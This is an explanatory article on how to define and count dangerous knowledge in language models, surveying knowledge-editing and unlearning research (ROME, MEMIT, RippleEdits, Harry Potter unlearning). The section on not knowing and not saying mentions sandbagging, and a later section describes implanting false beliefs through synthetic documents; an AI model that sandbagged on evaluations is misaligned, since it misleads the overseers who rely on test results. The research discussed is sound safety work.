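# What is the unit of dangerous knowledge inside a language model?

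## Five ways to count dangerous knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue or answer text a user gives it. It also learns a lot about the world, and a small part of that knowledge could help someone do serious harm with a pathogen, a toxic chemical or malicious software. Some researchers try to remove this dangerous knowledge from the model. Others run evaluations, which test whether a model has it. Developers also set hazard thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they must add safeguards or withhold the model.

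Each of these jobs needs a unit, a kind of thing to count. "Dangerous knowledge" could mean a named substance, a single statement about it, a set of instructions, a practised ability, or a conclusion drawn from harmless premises. Researchers often choose one of these without saying so, and this vagueness causes practical problems. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of which biology requests models refuse, it is hard to build strong safeguards that still allow scientific use without a clear definition of "hazardous" information.

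### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating nodes arranged in layers, with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. When text enters, each layer transforms it and passes the result on, until the last layer produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The intermediate numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with each input, while the weights stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, illustrates the layers with an image model, in which the first layers may detect edges and simple shapes and deeper ones combine these into faces or objects.

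Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen material, for instance to improve a model's legal answers or to make it decline certain requests. Because developers don't write the knowledge in by hand, they have no index of where it is stored and can't open the file and delete a particular fact.

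A developer can keep documents out of pretraining or change the weights afterwards. Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a different answer about a chosen fact. Unlearning aims to stop the model from showing some chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Researchers usually describe the target with two collections of text or questions, a forget set of what the model should lose and a retain set of what it should keep.

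A model can draw on knowledge in its weights or in the prompt, which is the text a user supplies. A closed-book test leaves the model with only its weights, while an open-book test includes the needed information in the prompt. A model that has lost a recipe may still explain it well if the user pastes it in.

Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Multiple-choice questions are popular because a computer can mark them. With four options, guessing gets 25 per cent right, which is called the chance level. A score of 30 per cent is only slightly better than guessing. Researchers who want to show that they have removed a subject from a model hope its score will fall to about 25 per cent.

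### One soufflé, five units

A soufflé is a convenient example because it is harmless and notoriously hard to get right. *Soufflés* (McGee, 2004) describes it as a sweet or savoury mix, lightened with egg-white foam, which oven heat then inflates. Suppose a government wanted language models to be no help to anyone making one. What knowledge would a model have to lose?

The model could lose an ingredient, such as egg white. An ingredient is an entity, a named thing about which a model may know many facts. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) explicitly adopts this unit. It defines the forget set as all the facts associated with the chosen entities, so forgetting the actor Jackie Chan means forgetting his profession, his birthplace, his films and everything else about him. But it is hard to decide where "everything else" stops. Yoon, Jun and No (2026)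 point out in *Position* that "forget Stephen King" might cover the novelist's life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film versions. Forgetting egg white would presumably include forgetting meringues, but it is less clear whether it would include forgetting the price of eggs.

A single fact, such as the oven temperature for a soufflé, is a smaller target. A fact links a subject to an object by a relation, as in "Paris, capital of, France" or "soufflé, baking temperature, 200 °C". It is easy to write a test for one fact, but each fact is related to others. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

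A recipe is an ordered set of steps that someone can write down, plus the corrections needed when a step fails. The corrections are a large part of its value. According to the magazine Chatelaine, most failed soufflés come from folding the batter too much, which bursts the air bubbles, or from beating the whites until they are too dry and grainy to stretch around the expanding steam. A recipe that includes those warnings differs from a bare list of steps, even if both have the same title.

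A cook also needs skill, the ability to perform a kind of task in new instances. Someone can read that the foam must be folded in gently and still flatten it. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) traces the distinction between facts and skills to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's 1949 contrast between knowing that and knowing how. Its example is a tennis player, who can learn the proper serving technique as a set of statements but needs practice to hit the serve. Part of any skill is tacit knowledge, know-how that people seldom write down or find hard to write down. *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference* (2026) cites Michael Polanyi's observation that humans can know more than they can tell, and adds that explicit instructions rarely cover everything a procedure requires.

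A language model cannot physically fold anything, but it can have a related skill, such as working out from a beginner's description why a particular batch collapsed. It may also help the beginner acquire the manual skill. The model's skill and the person's skill are different things to measure.

The usual terms don't clearly separate a recipe from a skill. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* classes explicit rules and strategies as declarative knowledge, which would put a written recipe among the facts. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) sorts knowledge into factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive (knowledge about one's own knowledge), and counts methods and algorithms as procedural, which would group the recipe with the skill of folding. Anyone trying to delete or test recipes and skills needs separate names for them, because a document can contain a whole recipe but not the skill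 of folding.

Finally, a model might have no soufflé recipe but know some food chemistry. Charles's law holds that a gas at constant pressure expands in proportion to its absolute temperature, so air warmed from 20 °C to 100 °C (293 to 373 kelvin) grows by about 27 per cent. Water in the mix turns to steam and adds to the expansion. Egg proteins set when heated and trap the bubbles (University of Richmond slides, *Cooking Eggs Part 2*, 2021). From this, McGee (2004), in *Rules of Thumb*, concludes that a hotter oven gives a higher rise and a faster fall, and that a thick mix rises and falls less easily. McGee also notes that the gas law accounts for the collapse at the table, because the air contracts and the steam condenses as the dish cools. So a reader with no recipe could work out how to make a soufflé by beating air into the mix, baking it hot and serving it at once, though finding the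 exact temperature would take a trial batch or two.

In composition, a conclusion or capability follows from several pieces of knowledge, none of which contains it alone. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) base much of their case in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* on composition. They describe knowledge as typically localised, like a specific fact, while capabilities emerge when many pieces of knowledge interact. Those pieces sometimes come from different fields, and sometimes all of them are harmless.

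The table sets out what the three jobs would amount to under each unit.

| Unit | "Removed" | "Tested" | "Over the limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: egg white | The model gives no correct information about egg white, however the user phrases the question. | Ask a broad range of questions about egg white. | The model answers more than an agreed share correctly. |
| Fact: oven temperature | The model no longer gives the right figure in any wording. | Ask for the temperature in several wordings. | The model gives the right figure reliably. |
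| Procedure: recipe and remedies | The model cannot produce a workable sequence or correct a failed step. | Have an experienced cook mark its instructions and its advice on common failures. | A cook could follow the instructions to a finished dish. |
| Skill: folding | The model can no longer diagnose an unfamiliar failure or coach someone through the technique. | Give it new failures to diagnose, and watch beginners fold with and without its help. | Its diagnoses match an expert's, or beginners who use it fold clearly better. |
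| Composition: food chemistry | The model cannot get from general chemistry to a method. | Withhold every recipe and ask it to work one out. | The method it derives produces a soufflé. |

These ways of counting can give different verdicts on the same model. If an engineer edits the oven temperature in a model so that it gives a wrong figure however the question is worded, the removal has worked by the standard of the fact. But the model may still work out that the oven should be hot when asked how heat acts on a foam of air, water and protein. Another model might recite a flawless recipe but fail to explain why a reader's soufflé rose on one side only, so it exceeds the limit for procedure but not for skill. Beginners in a kitchen trial might fold no better with help from a model that knows every relevant fact, because they lacked practice. Removing everything a model knows about egg white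 would defeat most soufflé questions, but it would also remove knowledge of omelettes, meringues and a fair amount of nutrition that belonged in the retain set.

### Not knowing and not saying

Every entry in the "removed" column describes how a model responds to questions, and a failure to answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The model may lack the answer, or it may have the answer and not give it because fine-tuning taught it to refuse, because the wording of the question happened not to elicit it, or because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test. Multiple-choice scores sometimes reveal that a model is withholding answers. If it gets only 5 per cent of a thousand four-option questions right, when guessing would earn about 25 per cent, ignorance cannot explain the score, and something in the model is steering it away from the right answers.

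A correct answer does not settle matters either. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asks whether a model knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a measure that does not hang on any single reply. For a given question, take every pair made of one correct and one plausible but wrong answer, score both, and compute

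K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs),

then average over the different wordings of the question. If the right temperature is 200 °C and the wrong candidates are 100, 150 and 250 °C, a model that ranks 200 above the first two and below the last has K = 2/3. The scores can come from outside, using the probabilities that the model assigns to words, or from inside, using a small classifier that reads its activations. Where the inside score beats every outside one by a clear margin, Gekhman and colleagues speak of hidden knowledge.

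Someone who wants to remove knowledge from a model needs to know how hard it is to bring back. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) treats knowledge as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger recovers the answer without changing the weights, and as erased if none does. This is a modest standard, and the paper accepts that light fine-tuning can restore part of what unlearning erased. Recovering removed knowledge through further training is called relearning.

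Yoon and colleagues want a stricter standard for the word "unlearning". It should mean that the altered model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Refusals, edits and suppressed answers would need other names. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses the word in almost the opposite way. It defines "untraining" as cancelling the effect of particular training examples, and "unlearning" as removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate. A model retrained without fifty soufflé recipes may well still learn about soufflés from a fifty-first, so it can satisfy Yoon and colleagues' definition and still have the concept. For hazardous knowledge, removing the whole concept is the relevant aim, but it is harder to check because nobody can list every text that touches on a concept.

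### Why the text alone does not settle the hazard

Even a perfect inventory of what a model knows would not show how dangerous the model is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why. A model usually has no reliable way to find out either. The oven temperature, for example, is useless to someone without an oven, and a pastry chef already knows it. It makes a difference to someone who has the eggs, the oven and the skill but lacks that number.

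Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the would-be user by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang objects that developers often leave their assumptions about these attributes unstated, which makes their test results hard to interpret or compare. This matters for uplift, the usual measure of added danger, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Uplift is undefined until the people and the resources are specified, so researchers who measure it in a laboratory trial must choose both.

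How dangerous a piece of knowledge is also depends on the rest of the task. For biological and chemical weapons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and executing complex procedures as barriers that some experts think still pose significant challenges for novices. It also describes an unresolved debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables people with little background. The answer affects which unit to count, because a novice may need a procedure and the skill to carry it out, whereas an expert may be missing a single fact. Automation could change the relevant unit again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) attributes the distinctive danger of automated research systems to their combination of knowledge with planning, procurement and physical execution.

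Removing dangerous knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues observe that a model that has lost detailed knowledge about security flaws might fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new contexts.

### Stand-ins for dangerous knowledge

A test made of truly dangerous questions, with an answer key, would be a dangerous document. Experiments on weapons development may also breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and governments classify much of the relevant data. Public research therefore relies on proxy knowledge, which is close to the dangerous kind but less hazardous. In a trial with people, the proxy may be a harmless laboratory task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. It may also be a set of exam questions, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan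 and colleagues, 2024).

How good a proxy is depends on the unit of knowledge. If soufflés had to be kept secret, researchers might publish on meringues instead. A meringue would be a very good proxy if the unit were an entity such as egg white, since both dishes start from the same beaten foam. It would be a poor proxy for the skill of folding that foam into a heavy base of yolks, milk and flour without flattening it, because a plain meringue has no such base.

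## Changing one fact: the ROME experiments and what followed

Much of the research on single facts began with the harmless aim of correcting a model's outdated or mistaken answers without the expense of retraining it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the place inside a model where it recalls a fact, then rewrote the weights there. They named the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. Their best-known example edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris.

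### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng and colleagues worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Each position in the model's text holds a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately.

Causal tracing, the search method used in the ROME experiments, compares three runs of the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", where the right answer is Seattle.

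1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy one saved activation back into its place, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation then raised it to 0.401, that activation's tracing effect would be 0.4.

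Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 statements and found that restoration worked well in the late layers at the end of the sentence and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. When they also disabled the feed-forward parts at the subject's last token, restoring the lower layers stopped helping. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it. Attention later copies this information to the end of the sentence.

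### Rewriting one matrix

A feed-forward layer contains two matrices, or grids of weights. The first helps turn the incoming activations into a long list of numbers, *k*. The second, *W*, turns *k* into the layer's output, *v* = *Wk*. Meng and colleagues treat *k* as a key that identifies the subject and *v* as the value stored under it. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they need the tower's key to retrieve a value that leads to the output "Rome".

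They get the key, *k*\*, by running the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and averaging the numbers that reach *W* at the last token. They get the new value, *v*\*, by a search. Starting from the layer's usual output, they adjust it until the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Then they replace *W* with

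*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Here *C* = *KKᵀ*, where the columns of *K* are keys from ordinary text (in practice, Wikipedia), and ᵀ turns columns into rows. *Λ* is the change in output that the edit needs, scaled so that *Ŵk*\* equals *v*\*. The correction is a column times a row, which is called a rank-one matrix.

By the same formula, the edit shifts the output for any other key *k* by *Λ* times the number (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. If that number is a tenth as large for the Louvre as for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre's output moves a tenth as far. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ keeps the number small for keys that are common in ordinary text.

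The edit worked well on the tests of the time. When Meng and colleagues asked an edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, it described a train journey to Rome. They also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into models. Across 7,500 of these edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 per cent of cases on the original wording and 96.4 per cent on paraphrases. On nearby subjects that should not change, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Plain fine-tuning also scored 100 per cent on the original wording, but it lowered the score on nearby subjects to 40.4 per cent.

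But ROME edits in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that edits can also fail when a prompt leaves out the subject's name. The edited model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". After an edit that made Jeff Bezos's mother tongue French, the model answered French whenever the prompt named him, but Spanish when it called him the founder of Amazon. The same edit can be both too narrow and too broad. One that changed where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage" but made "milk" less likely for cheddar and other cheeses.

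Later methods change more facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and according to the LessWrong post it can make thousands of edits, whereas ROME could make about ten before the model deteriorated. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) explains that MEMIT puts the keys of all the facts side by side in one matrix and the required changes in another, then solves for a single update. AlphaEdit adds the constraint *ΔK*₀ = 0, where *Δ* is the update and *K*₀ holds keys for knowledge that should be preserved, so those keys retrieve exactly what they did before. Park and colleagues' own method, SUIT, also removes from each key the features that many subjects share, such as being a proper noun.

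### Does a fact have an address?

Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer of GPT-J barely helped predict how well an edit at that layer would work. This weakens the idea, encouraged by ROME, that each fact has a layer that an engineer could look up and overwrite. They traced 652 facts that the model knew and tried editing each one at nine different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked very slightly worse for facts that tracing had placed there. Many facts seemed to sit elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, and ROME could still overwrite them from layer 6.

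They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the right answer, which is closer to what someone removing dangerous knowledge would want. Tracing helped little here too. Across five versions of the editing problem and four editing methods, it never explained more than an extra 3.2 per cent of the variation.

This is consistent with the original measurements, because Meng and colleagues compared averages, and on average both tracing effects and successful edits peak in the middle layers. In their first account, they even proposed that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that information builds up gradually across layers and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), Cao, Wang and Schütze compared models before and after successful edits. Most of the added support for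 the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers, although ROME and MEMIT change only feed-forward weights.

The place where tracing finds a fact need not be where an engineer can change it, and an engineer may be able to change it in several places. Inspecting one layer therefore can't show that a fact is gone. Hase and colleagues limit their claim to short English prompts and to models no larger than GPT-J.

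### The ripple test

If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, some other facts must change and others must stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests this with six criteria.

| Criterion | What it checks | Example after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the edit by a rule have changed. | Rome's landmarks include the Eiffel Tower. |
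| Compositionality I | The model combines the new fact with what it knows about the new object. | The Eiffel Tower is in Italy. |
| Compositionality II | The model applies the new fact when a question reaches the subject through another fact. | The tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built for the 1889 World's Fair is in Rome. |
| Subject aliasing | The new fact holds under the subject's other names. | The Iron Lady is in Rome. |
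| Preservation | Where a relation has several right answers, adding one leaves the others. | After an edit that adds an architect, Stephen Sauvestre is still one of the tower's architects. |
| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject stay the same. | The tower is still made of iron. |

Compositionality II has produced the worst results. Cao and colleagues ran 120 of the benchmark's edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. After ROME edits, the models gave the new answer to direct questions 96 and 99 per cent of the time, respectively, but to Compositionality II questions only 0 and 4 per cent of the time. With MEMIT, the Compositionality II figures were 0 and 3 per cent. A likely reason is that ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, and a question that only describes the subject may not produce that key at the edited layer.

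Methods that leave the weights unchanged don't always do better. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best overall results when RippleEdits first appeared, but the version that Cao and colleagues tried scored zero on Compositionality II in both models. Their own method, which adjusts activations while the model runs, scored 45 and 25 per cent, but had a lower success rate on direct questions, at 80 and 82 per cent.

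Edits also often spoil facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured five editors on GPT-J, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, the editors updated 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed with the edit and spoiled 64.7 per cent of those that should not have changed. This damage looks much worse than in the CounterFact results, probably because CounterFact checks *other* subjects, such as the Louvre. Different facts about the Eiffel Tower share a key, so it is harder to change one without affecting the others.

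### Editing the neighbours as well

One response is to work out which other facts an edit implies and change them all together. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects logical rules from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and has a language model judge which ones hold generally. One rule is that the First Lady of the United States is the president's spouse. When an edit names a new president, ChainEdit asks the model who that person's spouse is and updates the First Lady in the same batch.

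On Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's logical generalisation from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. The share of edits that took hold fell from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent, because MEMIT works poorly with several facts about one subject. A corrected version of MEMIT raised that share to 98.2 per cent.

Huang and colleagues go further with Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), which plans the changes to related facts together and limits the change where it would disturb facts that should stay the same. JNO skips an edit if the plan looks likely to fail. The table gives percentages on Llama 3 8B, with the two kinds of compositionality merged, as both teams report them.

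| Editor | Tested by | Edited fact | Logical generalisation | Compositionality | Aliases | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one fact | Dong and colleagues | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 75.7 | 38.0 | 31.2 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | Dong and colleagues | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 | 65.8 | 41.9 | 37.0 |
| MEMIT with neighbours | Huang and colleagues | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
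| AlphaEdit with neighbours | Huang and colleagues | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| SUIT with neighbours | Huang and colleagues | 98.7 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 68.5 | 58.2 | 47.6 |
| JNO | Huang and colleagues | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

The two teams' rows are not strictly comparable. Dong and colleagues undid each edit before making the next, while Huang and colleagues let edits accumulate. Huang and colleagues also gave every method the neighbouring facts, which probably explains much of the gap between their MEMIT score for logical generalisation and the 18.6 per cent in the first row. Scoring rules also differ between papers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) follows the benchmark's practice of scoring ripple effects only for successful edits, which left 18 to 99 of its 100 edits, depending on the method.

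The benchmark itself may also cause some of the failures. Suppose an edit changes the university someone attended, and the test then asks which city that university is in. A model that already had the wrong city for the university will fail even if the edit worked. Dong and colleagues therefore made versions of the test that use the model's own intermediate facts or supply them in the prompt. They left out MQuAKE, another 2023 benchmark of questions that chain several facts together, because they wanted to test logical rules more than combining simple facts.

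A harder problem is that an edit doesn't always determine what follows from it. If an edit makes Alice and Carol sisters, either Alice's father becomes Carol's father or Carol's father becomes Alice's. ChainEdit can list both options, but a person or another program has to choose.

### Does the model believe it?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining, which they call belief depth. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than the usual 350 °F.

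They compared three ways of implanting the false fact: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and synthetic document fine-tuning. The last method trained the model on 40,000 machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the false fact was true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't mention cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

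Then they tested the facts indirectly. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens wear out differently. They also challenged the model by telling it that its recent training contained a falsehood and by having a second model argue with it over four turns. Finally, they used simple classifiers to check whether the model's activations for the false statement looked like those for true ones.

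AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of the false fact without the rest. Prompted models used the fact in their work but tended to abandon it when challenged. Models trained on documents usually used the fact and kept it when challenged, and it was represented inside the model much like a true one. Blatant falsehoods were the exception. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

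The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaEdit, since Slocum and colleagues had to split a story of several paragraphs into single-sentence edits for it. But this difference also makes the result useful for choosing a unit. One sentence about an oven was not enough. They succeeded by implanting a whole account of cake baking, with background, reasons and consequences, and this worked in large part because the documents were varied.

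It is still hard to tell whether such a model really believes anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking whether it holds any other belief, and that the model may only be playing a role.

### Facts that arrive in the same paragraph

How a model first learned a fact also affects whether that fact can be removed without removing others. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then tried to make the models forget some of those facts. They used two common methods: training the models to make the unwanted facts less likely, and subtracting the weight changes produced by overtraining on those facts.

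Each attempt was scored by how much of the retain set the model kept as it lost the forget set. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, so the unlearning was not selective at all.

In 44 of 48 comparisons, models that had seen each fact in three paraphrases did as well as or better than models that had seen one wording. The gains were mostly modest, such as 0.65 against 0.57, but they are surprising because one might expect a better-learned fact to be harder to remove.

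Removing facts was harder when the training text was a short biography that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Scores ran from 0.45 to 0.61, and most were close to 0.5. They rose to between 0.52 and 0.66 when Wu and colleagues instead removed everything about 12 people, so that no biography mixed the two. Writing each biography as separate sentences, one per fact, also helped.

The models were small and learned the facts through fine-tuning, so pretraining may work differently. But ordinary documents look much more like the mixed biographies than like one-sentence lists. If the result carries over, one of two equally short and equally well-known facts on a regulator's list could be much harder to remove because of the paragraph it appeared in during training.

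### What a tester can do with a list of facts

Facts are a useful unit mainly because a regulator can list them. Two laboratories can then check the same entries and compare what share a model still gets right.

They would also need to agree on the questions. With ROME on Llama 2, a tester who asked directly would report that 99 per cent of the edits had worked, while one who described the subject without naming it would report 4 per cent. A usable entry would need to include aliases, the reversed question, a few descriptions and some related facts that should not change. Even RippleEdits, which does much of this, covers only a small fraction of an edit's possible effects on other facts and tests no more than two steps of reasoning.

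The number of edits also matters. When Huang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact requests, along with their neighbouring facts, in sequence on Llama 3 8B, the new answer held in about 62 per cent of cases with ROME and 63 per cent with MEMIT. With AlphaEdit it held in 98 per cent, so better methods seem to be reducing this problem, at least.

Other gaps are harder to close with a better editor. A model may be able to infer a deleted fact from others that nobody listed for deletion. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and a practised skill can't be written as a subject, relation and object. A list of facts about soufflés could include the oven temperature, but it has no obvious entry for recognising when the egg whites are stiff enough. The list would also count the oven temperature and the inventor's birthplace as one fact each, although only the temperature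 helps someone make a soufflé.

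## Erasing everything about one entity

Single facts are numerous and hard to change without disturbing others, so a regulator might prefer to treat the entity as the unit, listing names and requiring that a model contain no information about any of them. An early experiment tried to erase Harry Potter from a model, and it appeared to succeed until other researchers tested the model with different questions.

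### Forgetting Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They found that penalising the model for predicting the books' text was not enough, because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. A model penalised for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" may unlearn how people introduce themselves. So they tried to estimate what a model not trained on the books would predict at each point in the text.

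Eldan and Russinovich had GPT-4 pick out about 1,500 distinctive terms from the Harry Potter books and suggest a generic substitute for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They then recorded how Llama continued the altered text. They also trained a second copy of Llama further on the books, and lowered the score of any word that this copy favoured more strongly than the original did. Finally, they trained the original model to continue the real text with the resulting generic predictions.

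Afterwards, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as Hogwarts turning up in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more.

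Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that much of the knowledge about the books remained in the altered model. They suspected that the familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a high score required the distinctive terms that the training had discouraged. On trivia questions, the altered model did about as well as the original, and slightly better when the answers were short. A classifier reading the activations could pick the right answer to easy questions equally well in both models. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian also drew out facts about the books.

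The training also damaged related knowledge. Lynch and colleagues measured losses in knowledge of English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) records one reply from the altered model denying that J.K. Rowling wrote the series and another denying that the series exists. The training seems to have changed how the model continued a story much more than its ability to answer quiz questions.

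### A definition with two tests

Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, defined the target more exactly. They write each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, (*s*, *r*, *o*). The knowledge to remove about an entity *e* is then

*U*(*e*) = all triplets the model holds in which *s* = *e* or *o* = *e*.

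The model passes if its answer adds no triplets from *U*(*e*) to those already in the prompt. If someone asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", it has supplied the triplet (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort) and fails.

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses much the same unit and in practice collects the facts that Wikidata links directly to the entity.

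Under this definition, a fact linking two entities belongs to both. The triplet about Voldemort's defeat is in Voldemort's set as well as Harry's, so completely erasing Harry from a model also removes part of its knowledge about Voldemort. Some damage to neighbours is therefore unavoidable, and it will be greatest for entities that appear in many other entities' facts.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues use two tests. In the node unlearning test, the model is given a description with the name blanked out and must not supply the name. In the edge unlearning test, it is given the name and a relation, as in "Harry Potter studied at", and must not supply the object. The tests check both directions of a fact, which matters because a ROME edit changes only one.

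### Asking the model what it knows

A developer who wants to remove an entity may not have the training text or know which facts the model learned from it. Yamashita and colleagues get the facts from the model itself. They prompt it for triplets about the person, have the original model check each one, and train the current model to be less likely to produce those that pass. Then they prompt it again, so that facts missed in the first round can still appear. Between these rounds, they also train the model against explanatory passages that the original model wrote about the person.

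They tested this on 30 real people, one at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy on only the questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so every score started at 100. The last two columns cover 20 other people chosen at random.

| Model | Method | Target's name | Target's facts | Others' names | Others' facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Prompt telling it to forget | 22.6 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 84.4 |
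| Mistral 7B | Training against Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Self-made list and passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt telling it to forget | 33.5 | 86.1 | 31.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training against Wikipedia text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-made list and passages | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 70.3 |

Yamashita and colleagues checked both test scores after every five passes of training and recorded the results as soon as both reached zero, so a zero mainly shows that the method got there within the limit of 50 passes. The last two columns are more informative. The researchers' method did far less damage than training against Wikipedia text, but Llama still lost about half of its ability to name unrelated people from a description.

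The self-made lists were also quite incomplete, covering only 38 per cent of the target facts that Mistral had known and 43 per cent of those that Llama had known. Scores for the target still fell to zero, so the training evidently spread to unlisted facts. This spread helps to erase the target but can also damage knowledge about other people. When the researchers prompted for specific relations, such as birthplace or occupation, coverage rose to nearly 90 per cent and this damage shrank. Llama then kept 66.9 per cent of other people's names and 85.7 per cent of their facts.

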